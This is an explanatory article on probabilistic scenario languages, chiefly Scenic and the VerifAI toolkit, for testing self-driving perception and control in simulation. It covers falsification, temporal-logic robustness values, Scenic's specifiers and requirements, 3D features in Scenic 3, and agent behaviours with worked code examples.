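# Probabilistic scenario languages for testing learned perception and control

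## Background: testing a learned system in simulation

A probabilistic scenario language is a programming language in which one short program describes a range of situations. For example, an engineer may want to know how a self-driving car copes when a badly parked car pulls out ahead. She writes down the road, the cars on it and what they do, and gives a range of random values to anything that may vary, such as the gap to the kerb, the colour of the parked car or the moment it moves. This scenario program defines a probability distribution over situations. Other software samples situations from it, runs each one in a simulator and records where the system under test fails. Scenic, from the University of California, Berkeley, is such a language, and VerifAI, from the same group, is a toolkit that searches for the failures.

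Engineers use these tools mostly on systems that contain a neural network, because the usual ways of checking software break down there.

### What a detector is supposed to do

Formal verification checks software and hardware mathematically. It needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the system must satisfy. The verifier outputs yes or no, and usually accompanies a no with a counterexample, an execution that violates the property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) concludes that it may be impossible to write such a property for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

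The requirement "the car does not run over pedestrians" has two parts. The car must detect every pedestrian, and it must avoid every pedestrian it detects. Stating the first part formally requires describing the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle, and no such description exists in terms of pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) add in *CAMUS* that a procedure able to find the pedestrians in any image without mistakes would already perform the network's task.

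Checking the network on every possible image is also impractical. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits, and hardly any of these images look like a road. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper on networks that steer from camera images, reports that verification over all pixel values always produced counterexamples, which experts rejected because the images, some without any texture, were so unlike anything a camera would record. Networks with simpler inputs are easier to verify. Researchers have proved safety properties of a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but its inputs are quantities such as the position of the other aircraft, so the proofs don't cover perception.

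Without a definition, engineers can still score a detector against images with known contents. The usual scores are precision and recall. Suppose a set of images contains 10 cars, and the detector draws 12 boxes, of which 8 fit a real car. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, 8/12 or about 67%. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found, 8/10 or 80%. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected three cars in an image of one, giving it a recall of 100% and a precision of 33.3%.

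Such scores depend on which images were collected, and images of dangerous situations are scarce. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) reports that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet of a hundred cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need ten years on average to record one. Validating a vehicle at that level by driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Rarity also makes training harder. If one sample in a million is safety-critical and the others carry no useful signal, the estimated gradient used to adjust the network has at least a million times the variance of an estimate from the critical samples alone. This assumes independence, which Liu and Feng think holds best early in training. Real recordings also need labelling by hand, and people are unwilling to stage car accidents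 to get more of them.

### The closed loop

A detector's errors matter through their effect on what the vehicle does next. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) examines this effect in an automatic emergency braking system. A neural network classifies each camera image as containing a car or not. The braking controller uses that classification, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle to choose how hard to brake. How much the vehicle slows affects the distance, the next image and the next classification. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's outputs change what it senses next. In a fuller driving system, a planner between perception and the controller chooses a path or manoeuvre.

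Many misclassifications are harmless when the whole control loop is considered. In the same study, a network failed to recognise a car in a generated picture that corresponded to a distance of 4.88 m. This did not affect braking, because the system relied on the camera only beyond 30 m and on radar at shorter distances. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) extended this point to research on adversarial examples, which are small perturbations of an image that make a network misclassify it. The paper argued that most of this research ignored the system around the network, and so could not distinguish errors that cause a crash from those that do not.

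The closed loop also offers a way around the specification problem. Seshia and colleagues had proposed leaving the network unspecified and writing the property for the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every other object while moving. This property fits on one line and does not refer to pixels, but it does not completely define good driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (a 2018 paper on estimating accident rates) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that counts as correct depends on who else was in danger and on whether the specification forbids running red lights outright. A distance property avoids the question because it covers only one thing that everybody wants.

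A simulator can run the loop without a road. It computes the state of a virtual world in small time steps, each from the previous state and the current inputs. At each step it can also render what the vehicle's sensors would record, a camera image or a cloud of laser range points, and pass that to the real detector and controller. The sequence of states is called the trajectory. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) treats the simulator as a black box that takes a configuration and returns a trajectory, so the same tool can work with many simulators.

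Because the simulator places the pedestrian, her exact position is known, and every rendered image can be labeled correctly and automatically. This supplies the missing definition, though only in a limited way. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the simulator as a function *g* from scene parameters *s* to images and the network as a function *f* from images to outputs. A property can then require that, for every *s*, the output *f*(*g*(*s*)) agree with the pedestrians listed in *s*. But "pedestrian" now means whatever the simulator draws as one, and how well that carries over to a real street remains an open question in each case.

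### Why a designer wants a distribution

In this field, a scene is one configuration of objects at one instant, including their positions, headings and other properties. A concrete scenario is a scene together with the way its agents act afterwards, which is enough to run one simulation. A simulator will run any configuration, including absurd ones. Fremont and colleagues consider an engineer who wants training images of cars on a road and places 12 cars uniformly at random. At best the cars face sideways or backwards, and at worst they overlap, which is physically impossible.

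A rough calculation shows why drawing scenes at random and discarding the bad ones is impractical. Suppose each of 12 cars independently takes any heading with equal probability, and must point within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. One car does so with probability 20/360, or 1/18, so all 12 do with probability (1/18)<sup>12</sup>, about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Requiring the cars to be on the road and clear of each other lowers the probability further.

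The engineer could place the cars by hand, but each scene would test only one case. She could also let the environment do anything, as verification of device drivers and similar software often does, but Seshia and colleagues expected this to produce too many spurious bug reports in traffic. For example, an oncoming car that always swerves into the test vehicle will defeat any controller, and its designer learns nothing from the failure. A distribution is a compromise between these approaches, because it specifies which scenes can occur and how often. The engineer can fit the gap between two cars to measured traffic, or describe bumper-to-bumper queues in about 20 lines and get a different queue with each sample. Rain at midnight is no harder to sample than sunshine at noon. When a scene produces a failure, she can fix most of its features and let one vary, to find out which feature was responsible.

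Random sampling can also combine conditions that nobody thought to combine. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal accident in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a human test designer would be unlikely to think of. A program that randomly varies vehicle colour and weather would eventually produce it, but only if its author had allowed for white trucks and bright skies. This dependence on the ranges the author chooses is a persistent weakness of the method.

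### Falsification and the robustness value

Falsification uses a simulator to search for a starting state and a sequence of inputs whose trajectory violates a system's specification. Such a case is called a counterexample. Falsification can find bugs but cannot prove their absence, and Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia say that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for systems this complex. A counterexample also does not show how often the failure occurs. The 2018 paper on rare events addressed this separate problem by estimating the probability, under a distribution of ordinary traffic, that a safety measure drops below a threshold.

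The property itself has to be precise enough for a computer to check. Temporal logic serves this purpose. It extends ordinary logic with operators about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic and metric temporal logic, the variants common in this field, apply these operators to measured quantities over stretches of real time. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance in metres between the ego vehicle (the vehicle from whose viewpoint the scenario is defined, usually the one under test) and the car ahead. "Always stay more than 5 m from the other car", for a run of six seconds, becomes

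G<sub>[0,6]</sub> (*d*(*t*) > 5)

where G stands for "always" (globally) and the brackets give the time window.

A trajectory either satisfies this formula or does not, but a bare yes or no gives a search little to go on. The robustness value supplies a number. For the condition *d*(*t*) > 5 at one moment, it is the margin *d*(*t*) − 5. For "always", it is the smallest margin over the window:

ρ = min<sub>t</sub> (*d*(*t*) − 5)

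Here are two invented runs, with one reading per second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 30 | 22 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Run A, distance − 5 | 25 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | **1.2** | 3 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 30 | 21 | 13 | 8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Run B, distance − 5 | 25 | 16 | 8 | 3 | **−0.9** | 0.5 | 4 |

Run A has a robustness value of 1.2, so it satisfies the property with 1.2 m to spare at the closest point. Run B has a value of −0.9, so it is a counterexample, although the car kept its distance at six of the seven readings. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive. Among the other operators, "eventually" takes the largest margin over the window, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" flips the sign.

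Robustness depends on the time window as well as the threshold. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. One throttle setting gives a robustness value of +0.42, and the car passes even though it exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes. Another gives −0.21, and the car fails. Because the minimum records only the worst moment, a car that dips to 4.1 m for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds.

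Because robustness is a number, falsification can be treated as optimisation. The search looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness value and stops when the value goes below zero, so near misses help guide it. The minima and maxima in the definition mean the function is not smooth, and the simulator is usually opaque, so most methods rely on the results of previous runs instead of derivatives. Methods are usually compared by the number of simulations they need to find the first counterexample. By that measure, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to propose each next input, beat the established tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications.

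The braking study shows how the robustness value can reflect a perception error. The property required the distance to the car ahead to stay positive, meaning no collision. The vehicle started at 27 mph, 45 m behind the other car, and a dim picture showed that car in the middle of the road. The network missed it, and the robustness value was −23.86. When the researchers moved the car to one side of the picture and kept speed, distance and brightness the same, the value rose to 9.09 and the braking system avoided the collision.

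### Where the approach comes from

Falsification tools for conventional controllers, such as Breach and S-TaLiRo, date from around 2010. The Berkeley group around Sanjit Seshia later applied falsification to systems with learned components. Its braking study, which Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia presented at the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2017, was by their account the first to falsify temporal-logic properties of a closed loop containing machine learning. The paper on semantic adversarial learning followed at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2018. The group released Scenic as a technical report that year and published it in 2019 at PLDI, the main conference on programming language design. VerifAI, which uses Scenic to model environments, appeared at CAV in 2019. Seshia's 2021 workshop slides, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, present Scenic and VerifAI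 as a single workflow, from a scenario program through falsification to tests on a track.

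## How a Scenic program describes a scene

The workflow starts with a scenario program. The finished example in this section places a badly parked car in front of a camera. Fremont and colleagues develop it step by step in their article on Scenic 2, the version that added moving agents, and the code below uses that version's syntax. In Scenic 3, the current major version, the word `new` goes before every object that a program creates.

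### A car on the road

Three lines are enough for a first scenario:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads a world model, a library that lists the kinds of object in one simulator and the layout of its roads. This one describes the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose graphics engine can render road images. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, and the library defines cars. The second line creates a car and assigns it to `ego`, which makes it the viewpoint for the rendered images. The third line creates another car.

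The program gives neither car a position. Both take theirs from the class `Car`, a template that holds a default value for every property. In simplified form it reads:

```
class Car:
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
    width: self.model.width
    position: Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
```

In Scenic, a region is a set of points. `road` is a region, and `Point on road` picks one of its points uniformly at random. `roadDirection` is a vector field that assigns the direction of traffic to every point, and the operator `at` gives the direction at a particular point. `self` is the object being created. So each car appears somewhere on the road network and faces the way traffic flows there. With this default, all 12 cars in the earlier calculation would face the right way without any discarded scenes.

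### Distributions and local coordinates

To put the second car in front of the camera, the engineer overrides its default position:

```
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

`Range` is a uniform distribution over an interval. Scenic also has `Uniform` for an even choice among listed values, `Discrete` for a weighted choice, and normal distributions with or without cut-offs. The two numbers after `offset by` are the distances in metres to the ego's right and ahead of it. The car therefore appears 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego and up to 10 m to either side, and its heading still follows the road.

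Real cars are rarely exactly parallel to the road. The phrase `facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection` lets a car deviate from the road's direction by up to five degrees either way. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle anticlockwise from north, so every car would point roughly north. The operator `relative to` interprets an angle or an offset in another coordinate system. `roadDirection` is a vector field, which supplies its own coordinate system at each point, and Scenic evaluates it at the position of the car being defined. Writing `relative to ego` instead would measure the angle from the ego's heading.

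A variable assigned a random value holds a single draw, so after `x = Range(0, 1)`, both entries of the pair `(x, x)` are always the same number. The function `resample` makes an independent draw from the same distribution. But Scenic evaluates default values separately for each object, so two cars with a random default model can have different models.

### A parked car, then a badly parked one

A parked car needs a place by the kerb:

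```
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
Car left of spot by 0.25
```

The world model defines `curb` as a region, and `visible curb` is the part of it within the ego's view. An `OrientedPoint` such as `spot` has a position and a heading but no body, so it serves as a local coordinate system and does not appear in the scene. Because the preferred orientation of `curb` is `roadDirection`, `spot` points along the road. "Left of `spot`" therefore means away from the kerb, whichever way the street runs on the map, and the car is 25 cm from the kerb.

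The badly parked version adds a random angle and widens the gap:

```
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
Car facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    left of spot by 0.5
```

`Range` chooses an angle between 10 and 20 degrees. The program multiplies it by 1 or −1, with equal probability, so the nose of the car points either out into the road or in towards the kerb. The car's other properties, including its model and colour, still come from the library's defaults.

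### Specifiers

The phrases after the class name, such as `left of spot by 0.5`, are specifiers. Fremont and colleagues define a specifier as a function. Its inputs are the values of zero or more properties of the new object, called its dependencies, and its outputs are the values of one or more other properties. It can set some of these optionally, which means that another specifier may override them. These are examples from Scenic 2:

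| Specifier | Depends on | Sets | Sets optionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| `with model BUS` | nothing | model | |
| `at (120, 300)` | nothing | position | |
| `on road` | nothing | position | heading |
| `left of spot by 0.5` | width | position | heading |
| `left of (120, 300) by 0.5` | heading, width | position | |
| `facing 20 deg` | nothing | heading | |
| `facing roadDirection` | position | heading | |
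| `facing toward ego` | position | heading | |

The two `left of` rows differ because `spot` has a direction and a bare pair of coordinates does not. With coordinates, "left" has to mean the new car's left, which depends on its heading.

Several specifiers position or turn objects relative to the ego's line of sight, because a camera image depends on the viewing angle. `beyond taxi by (0, 3)` places an object 3 m past the taxi along that line. `apparently facing 90 deg` turns an object so that its left side faces the ego's camera. For curved roads, `following roadDirection for 10` places an object 10 m along the direction of traffic, following any bends.

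An ordinary object-oriented language would handle this with a constructor, a function that takes finished values and returns the object. To place a car half a metre left of the kerb, the programmer would pick a car model at random, compute the position from the kerb, the gap and half the model's width, and then pass both position and model to the constructor. The model appears twice, and the programmer has to know how the library chooses models. A special constructor for placing cars to the left of things would hide these steps, but every combination of specifiers would need its own constructor. Scenic 2 has 11 forms of position specifier and four forms of heading specifier, so covering the pairs alone could take 44 constructors. Separate specifiers avoid this because the programmer can combine them freely and in any order.

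Scenic then determines which specifier sets which property and in what order to evaluate the specifiers. It does this in five steps, illustrated here with `Car left of spot by 0.5, with model BUS`.

1. *Ambiguity check.* If two specifiers both set the same property non-optionally, Scenic stops with an error. Here `left of` sets the position and `with` sets the model, so there is no conflict. `Car at (120, 300), left of spot` would fail.
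2. *Property set.* Scenic collects every property that the new object must have, from the specifiers and from the class. The car needs a position, heading, model, width, length, speed and several more.
3. *Precedence.* Each property gets exactly one source. A non-optional specifier comes before an optional one, and an optional one before the class default. The position comes from `left of` instead of `Point on road`. The heading also comes from `left of`, which optionally copies the heading of `spot`. The width has no specifier and keeps its default, `self.model.width`.
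4. *Dependency graph.* Scenic records which sources need the results of which others. The position needs the width, and the width needs the model. If the graph contains a cycle, Scenic stops with an error.
5. *Evaluation in topological order*, an order in which every value comes after the values it depends on. The model comes first, then the width, then the position.

For example, suppose `spot` is at (100, 50) on a road that runs north, and the bus is 2.5 m wide. Scenic measures the 0.5 m gap to the side of the bus, but `position` is the bus's centre, so Scenic puts the centre at 100 − 0.5 − 1.25 = 98.25 m on the east-west axis. Without `with model BUS`, the sampler might draw a car 1.8 m wide and put its centre at 98.6 m. If an engineer typed 98.6 by hand and later replaced the car with the bus, the gap between bus and kerb would be 15 cm instead of 50 cm.

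In the badly parked version, `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` sets the heading non-optionally, so it replaces the heading copied from `spot`. The new heading depends on the position, so Scenic determines the properties in the order model, width, position, heading. `Car left of (120, 300), facing toward ego` has no valid order because its position and heading depend on each other. The bare coordinates have no left side without the car's heading, and the direction to the ego depends on the car's position.

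### Requirements

Scenic never outputs a scene in which the two cars overlap, although none of the programs above includes this requirement. By default, Scenic 2 requires that every object lie inside the workspace (the region available to the scenario), that no two objects intersect, and that every object be visible from the ego. The visibility requirement exists because an object outside the picture does not affect a rendered image. The engineer can switch it off for a single object, such as a car that starts out of sight and arrives later.

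These defaults can change a distribution in ways that are not visible in the program text. Suppose the badly parked car is 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, the kerb is straight, and the workspace ends at the kerb. In Scenic 2, `left of spot` depends on the car's width but not on its heading, so a gap of 0.5 m puts the centre 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 m from the kerb at every angle. A car turned by an angle θ reaches 0.9 cos θ + 2.25 sin θ metres sideways from its centre. At 10 degrees this is 1.28 m, and the car fits. At 20 degrees it is 1.62 m, and one corner is about 20 cm over the kerb. The limit is near 13.5 degrees, so a program that draws angles evenly between 10 and 20 would output only the lower third of them for this car. With the original gap of 0.25 m, no angle in the range would fit. An engineer who needs the steeper angles has to widen the gap further, and would do well to plot the generated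 scenes instead of trusting the ranges in the program.

Users add their own conditions with `require`. The following program asks for a car that is roughly oncoming:

```
carB = Car with viewAngle 30 deg,
    offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
require carB can see ego
```

In Scenic 2, `can see` checks whether an object's bounding box falls within a certain distance and angle of the viewer. A car whose 30-degree view cone contains the ego must be pointing roughly at it. The car's class still aligns it with traffic, so Scenic has to find a place where traffic comes toward the ego. The tutorial in Scenic's documentation points out that this would be awkward to write without a requirement, because the engineer would have to work out every ego position that leaves room for an oncoming car 20 to 40 m ahead, ruling out one-way roads, for example. With `require`, she can place the ego anywhere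 and state the condition.

A number in brackets makes the requirement soft:

```
require[0.5] carB can see ego
```

A soft requirement is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability, such as 0.5. The section after next covers how sampling achieves this. Soft requirements are useful for training sets, where an engineer may want at least 90% of the images to contain a car on the right side of the road.

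Because a requirement is a separate statement, it can narrow a scenario that somebody else wrote. For example, an engineer can import a general taxi scenario from a library and add one line requiring the taxi to be on Fifth Avenue, without changing the library file.

### Mutation, and how general a scenario should be

Engineers often start from one scene that they already have, such as a recorded near miss. They can write it down with exact coordinates and then add noise:

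```
taxi = Car at (120, 300), facing 37 deg
mutate taxi
```

`mutate taxi` adds Gaussian noise to the taxi's position and heading. By default the standard deviation is 1 m for position and 5 degrees for heading, and `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so it discards a variation that pushes the taxi into another car. `mutate` without a name applies to every object in the scene.

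Fremont and colleagues arrange scenarios along a range from specific to general. The most specific is a concrete scene, such as a car at 1.2 m by 4 m. Next is the same scene with noise, which places the car near that point. A structured scenario such as "a badly parked car" is broader, and "a car on the road" is the most general. An engineer can start with a general scenario and add requirements, or start with a known failure and generalize it. Fremont and colleagues think the structured middle is probably the most useful part of the range. For example, adding noise to one badly parked car would only produce cars near the same spot, and placing a car at random on the road would almost never produce bad parking, but the short program produces badly parked cars on any street in the map.

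Besides its objects, a scene has global parameters, such as time of day and weather. A `param` statement sets them to fixed or random values, which Scenic passes to the simulator without interpreting them. Scenic likewise leaves appearance to the simulator. In Grand Theft Auto V, for example, the shapes of the car models are fixed, but a scenario program can vary their colour because the game exposes it.

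To connect Scenic to a new simulator, an engineer writes a library of the simulator's object types and geometry, and an interface that converts scenes into the simulator's input format. Scenic also has a driving library whose lanes, roads, cars and pedestrians are not tied to any one simulator. Fremont and colleagues ran one unchanged program in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL.

### No branching on random values

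Scenic programs look like Python and can contain loops, functions and conditions. However, an `if` or a loop may not depend on a random value except inside behaviours, the routines that control agents during a simulation. This restriction makes sampling more efficient because it lets Scenic work out beforehand how every random quantity in the scene depends on the others, and use that structure to exclude parts of the search space that would violate the requirements.

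This limits what a program can express. An engineer can't write "if the vehicle is a bus, add a bus stop", or draw a random number *n* and place *n* parked cars in a loop. Every sample of a basic scene therefore contains the same list of objects, although their properties vary.

Often a random value can do the work of a branch. The badly parked car already contains an example. A Python programmer might toss a coin and use `if` to turn the car left or right, whereas the Scenic program multiplies by a random sign. To pick a road with two lanes, the program can filter the list of roads and choose uniformly from what remains:

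```
twoLane = filter(lambda r: len(r.lanes) == 2, network.roads)
ego = Car on Uniform(*twoLane)
```

A requirement can also link two random values, since "if A then B" can be written as "not A, or B". This slows sampling because the sampler has to discard scenes that break the requirement. To vary which objects appear, an engineer using Scenic 2 can define several small scenarios and have the program choose among them at random when the simulation runs.

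### Scenic 3 and the third dimension

The first two versions of Scenic modelled the world as a flat map and every object as a rectangle on it. This suits most traffic but rules out some ordinary scenes, such as a robot vacuum cleaner under a table. The two rectangles overlap on the map, so Scenic 2 treated the objects as colliding and discarded the scene. A single heading also cannot describe the orientation of a climbing aircraft. The most serious gap for perception was that Scenic 2 ignored occlusion, so a car hidden behind a building still counted as visible. When the program's output was used to label training images, such cars made the labels wrong, and users had to remove those images by hand.

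The group presented Scenic 3 at CAV in 2023. According to Scenic's list of changes, it added native 3D geometry, exact shapes and visibility checks that account for occlusion. An object's shape can now be any 3D mesh, a surface made of small triangles, which the engineer can load from standard file formats. Scenic 3 also checks exactly whether an object lies inside a region. Earlier versions checked only the object's corners, so a long bus on a tight bend could pass with its middle over the inner kerb.

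In three dimensions, Scenic replaces the single heading with three angles. Yaw turns an object left or right, pitch tilts its nose up or down, and roll tips it sideways. Scenic applies them in that order, starting from the orientation stored in `parentOrientation`, which by default matches the global coordinate system. Specifiers that place one object relative to another set this property to the other object's orientation. To put an aircraft 100 m ahead of another, facing the same way but upside down, the engineer writes `new Object ahead of plane by 100, with roll 180 deg`. Some older phrases became ambiguous in three dimensions, so they now have two forms. `facing toward` changes only the yaw, so an aircraft turns towards the runway and stays level, while `facing directly toward` also changes the pitch, lowering its nose.

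To place one car 10 m ahead of another on a hill, a Scenic program needs both `ahead of` and `on`. `ahead of` alone would put the car inside the slope, and `on road` alone would put it at a random place on the road. Scenic 2 did not allow the two together because both set the position. Scenic now resolves this with a modifying specifier, which the *Specifiers Reference* describes as one that adjusts a value another specifier has already set. For `ahead of car by 10, on road`, Scenic first computes the point 10 m ahead and then projects it onto the road surface. `on` is so far the only modifying specifier. It also places the bottom of the object on the surface instead of its centre, so a chair does not sink halfway into the floor.

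Both phrases also suggest an orientation. Scenic 3 ranks such suggestions by number, with 1 the strongest, in place of the old division into optional and non-optional. The tutorial shows the effect on one object as the program becomes more explicit:

| Program | Orientation comes from | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100` | the plane | 3 |
| the same, `on ground` | the ground | 2 |
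| the same, `with parentOrientation (0, 90 deg, 0)` | the explicit angles | 1 |

The five steps change only slightly. Two specifiers conflict only if they set the same property at the same priority, and each property may have one modifying specifier in addition to its main source.

The tutorial's largest example uses these features for a Mars rover that can climb over rocks. The program creates ground with 60 small hills, a rover and a goal on the far side. Between the rover and the goal it places a bottleneck, which is a rock with a pipe on either side and a gap between the pipes 1.2 times the width of the rover. A requirement keeps the direction to the bottleneck within 10 degrees of the direction to the goal, so the path planner has to consider climbing over the rock. The pipes override `parentOrientation`, because otherwise each would tilt to lie along the slope beneath it.

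Scenic's *Visibility System* distinguishes between a viewer's visible region and a visibility check in Scenic 3. The visible region contains everything within the viewer's viewing distance and angles, even if something blocks the view. A visibility check sends out rays, whose density the engineer can set, and tests whether any of them reaches the target without hitting something else first. `can see` uses this check, so a car with only its bonnet showing counts as visible. The specifier `visible` is stricter, because it also places the target's centre inside the visible region unless another specifier sets the position.

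By default, Scenic 3 no longer requires every object to be in the ego's view, so an older program may produce images without the car it was written to show. The `Car` class for Grand Theft Auto V turns the requirement back on, but other libraries may not. Scenic 3 also accepts requirements in temporal logic, and it can save a sampled scene as a short sequence of bytes and restore it later, which is useful for keeping scenes that cause failures.

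Scenic 3.1.0 is available on the Python Package Index, the public repository for Python software. Its upload record lists Python 3.13.7, which was released in August 2025, so the package dates from then or later. Under the project's version numbering, a program written for one release should run in later releases with the same first digit, so the 3D syntax described here should work in 3.1 without changes.

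## How a program describes behaviour over time, in Scenic and in other scenario languages

To make the badly parked car pull out as the ego approaches, the program must also describe what the car does after the first instant. A Scenic program with moving objects therefore outputs an initial scene and a policy, which is a rule for choosing every agent's actions at each later moment. An agent is an object that acts during the simulation, and an action is an instantaneous operation, such as setting the throttle or switching on the headlights.

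Scenic does not output a finished trajectory because it has no model of physics. A program can make a car brake at 80% strength, but the simulator computes how quickly the car slows down. If *s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t</sub> are the scenes up to now, the policy π returns the next actions:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = π(*s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t</sub>)

The simulator then computes *s*<sub>t+1</sub> from the current state, these actions and whatever the system under test does. The policy may be random, so the same history can lead to different actions. It also needs the whole history, because an agent's next action can depend on past events. Fremont and colleagues describe a car that drives normally for a random 15 to 30 seconds, stops for five, and then repeats this with a new random interval. Its next action depends on when it last stopped, which the current scene does not show.

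### Behaviours

A behaviour is the routine that controls one agent. The Scenic 3 code below makes the badly parked car pull out. The program also needs a road map, which the engineer names in a `param` statement or on the command line.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior PullOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior(laneToFollow=ego.lane)

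ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 20))
```

The parked car waits until the ego is within `gap` metres, a distance that Scenic draws between 10 and 20 for each scene. It then runs `FollowLaneBehavior`, a library routine that computes throttle and steering in an endless loop and issues them with `take`. Both `take` and `wait` pause a behaviour until the next time step, when it continues from where it stopped. `do` runs another behaviour until it finishes.

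When the ego is the system under test, the program gives it no behaviour, because the ego's own software drives it. For example, *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connected Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system. For the ego, the Scenic program set only a start and a destination.

Ito and Azumi's experiment also suggests why agents that react to the ego are useful. The ego approached an intersection with blind corners while another vehicle came from the side. In the baseline, the program placed that vehicle anywhere on its approach lane and released it after a random delay. In the constrained version, the vehicle started near the intersection and set off when the ego came close. Ito and Azumi counted a run as an edge case if the two vehicles crossed the same point less than 2 seconds apart, or if at any moment they were less than 3 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. The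 baseline produced 10 edge cases in 25 runs, and the constrained version produced 20. The constrained version changed both the starting place and the trigger, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

Inside a behaviour, `if` and `while` may depend on random values, which Scenic draws while the simulation runs. In one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a driver brakes when a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. The behaviour draws the threshold once, between 4 and 7 m, so the driver's caution stays constant, and it draws a new braking strength at every step, with a mean of 0.8.

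### One time step

Scenic divides time into equal steps. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the default step is 0.1 seconds. Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* gives the order of events within a step, here slightly condensed:

1. *Scenarios.* Scenic checks whether the run has already violated a temporal requirement, for example an "always" condition that has just become false. It then checks time limits and resumes the compose blocks, the parts of a program that start and stop smaller scenarios.
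2. *Recording.* Scenic saves any values that the program asks it to record.
3. *Monitors.* Each Scenic monitor runs for one step and may reject or end the simulation.
4. *Ending.* If anything has ended the simulation, Scenic checks the requirements that only the end can settle, such as "eventually" conditions, and stops.
5. *Behaviours.* Each agent's behaviour runs until it takes actions or waits.
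6. *Actions.* Scenic sends the chosen actions to the simulator.
7. *Physics.* The simulator advances by one step.
8. *Reading back.* Scenic updates the position, speed and other changing properties of every object.

Suppose the ego approaches the parked car at 10 m/s, so the distance shrinks by 1 m per step, and Scenic has drawn a gap of 15 m. The parked car's behaviour reads 15.3 m in one step and waits, then reads 14.3 m in the next, leaves the loop and sets the throttle. The ego can therefore be up to 1 m closer than the drawn gap when the car starts, and a shorter time step would reduce this error.

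Scenic reads the new state only after every agent has chosen its actions, so all agents decide from the same scene, and a car can respond to another car's braking one step later at the earliest. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, the tutorial on moving agents, notes that the result can still depend on which agent runs first if behaviours communicate through global variables. By default, agents run in the order in which the program defines them.

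In the platform that Shenoy, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving*, the simulator sends the true position, heading and speed of every object to a server that runs the Scenic program, and the server returns the scripted agents' actions. These agents therefore act on exact distances, while the system under test has to estimate them from its sensors.

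Scenic rejects any run that violates a requirement, discarding the simulation and sampling a new one. A rejected run is neither a pass nor a failure, because it lies outside the scenario. An engineer who wants to test whether the ego keeps 5 m from the parked car could easily make the mistake of writing that condition as a requirement. Scenic would then discard all the runs in which the ego came too close, which are the ones she wanted to find. The condition belongs in the system's specification, which VerifAI's property monitor checks.

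### Interrupts

Engineers often want an existing behaviour with one complication added. Scenic provides interrupts for this, so that they don't have to edit the original. The next example, adapted from Fremont and colleagues, is a car that follows its lane, overtakes slow traffic and avoids collisions:

```
behavior CarefulDriver():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToNextObstacle() < 20:
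        do Overtake()
    interrupt when self.timeToCollision() < 5:
        do AvoidCollision()
```

At the start of every time step, Scenic tests both conditions. If one is true, Scenic pauses the running code and starts the handler under that condition. If both are true, Scenic runs the handler that comes later in the program, which can also interrupt the earlier handler partway through. Collision avoidance therefore takes precedence over overtaking, and overtaking over lane following.

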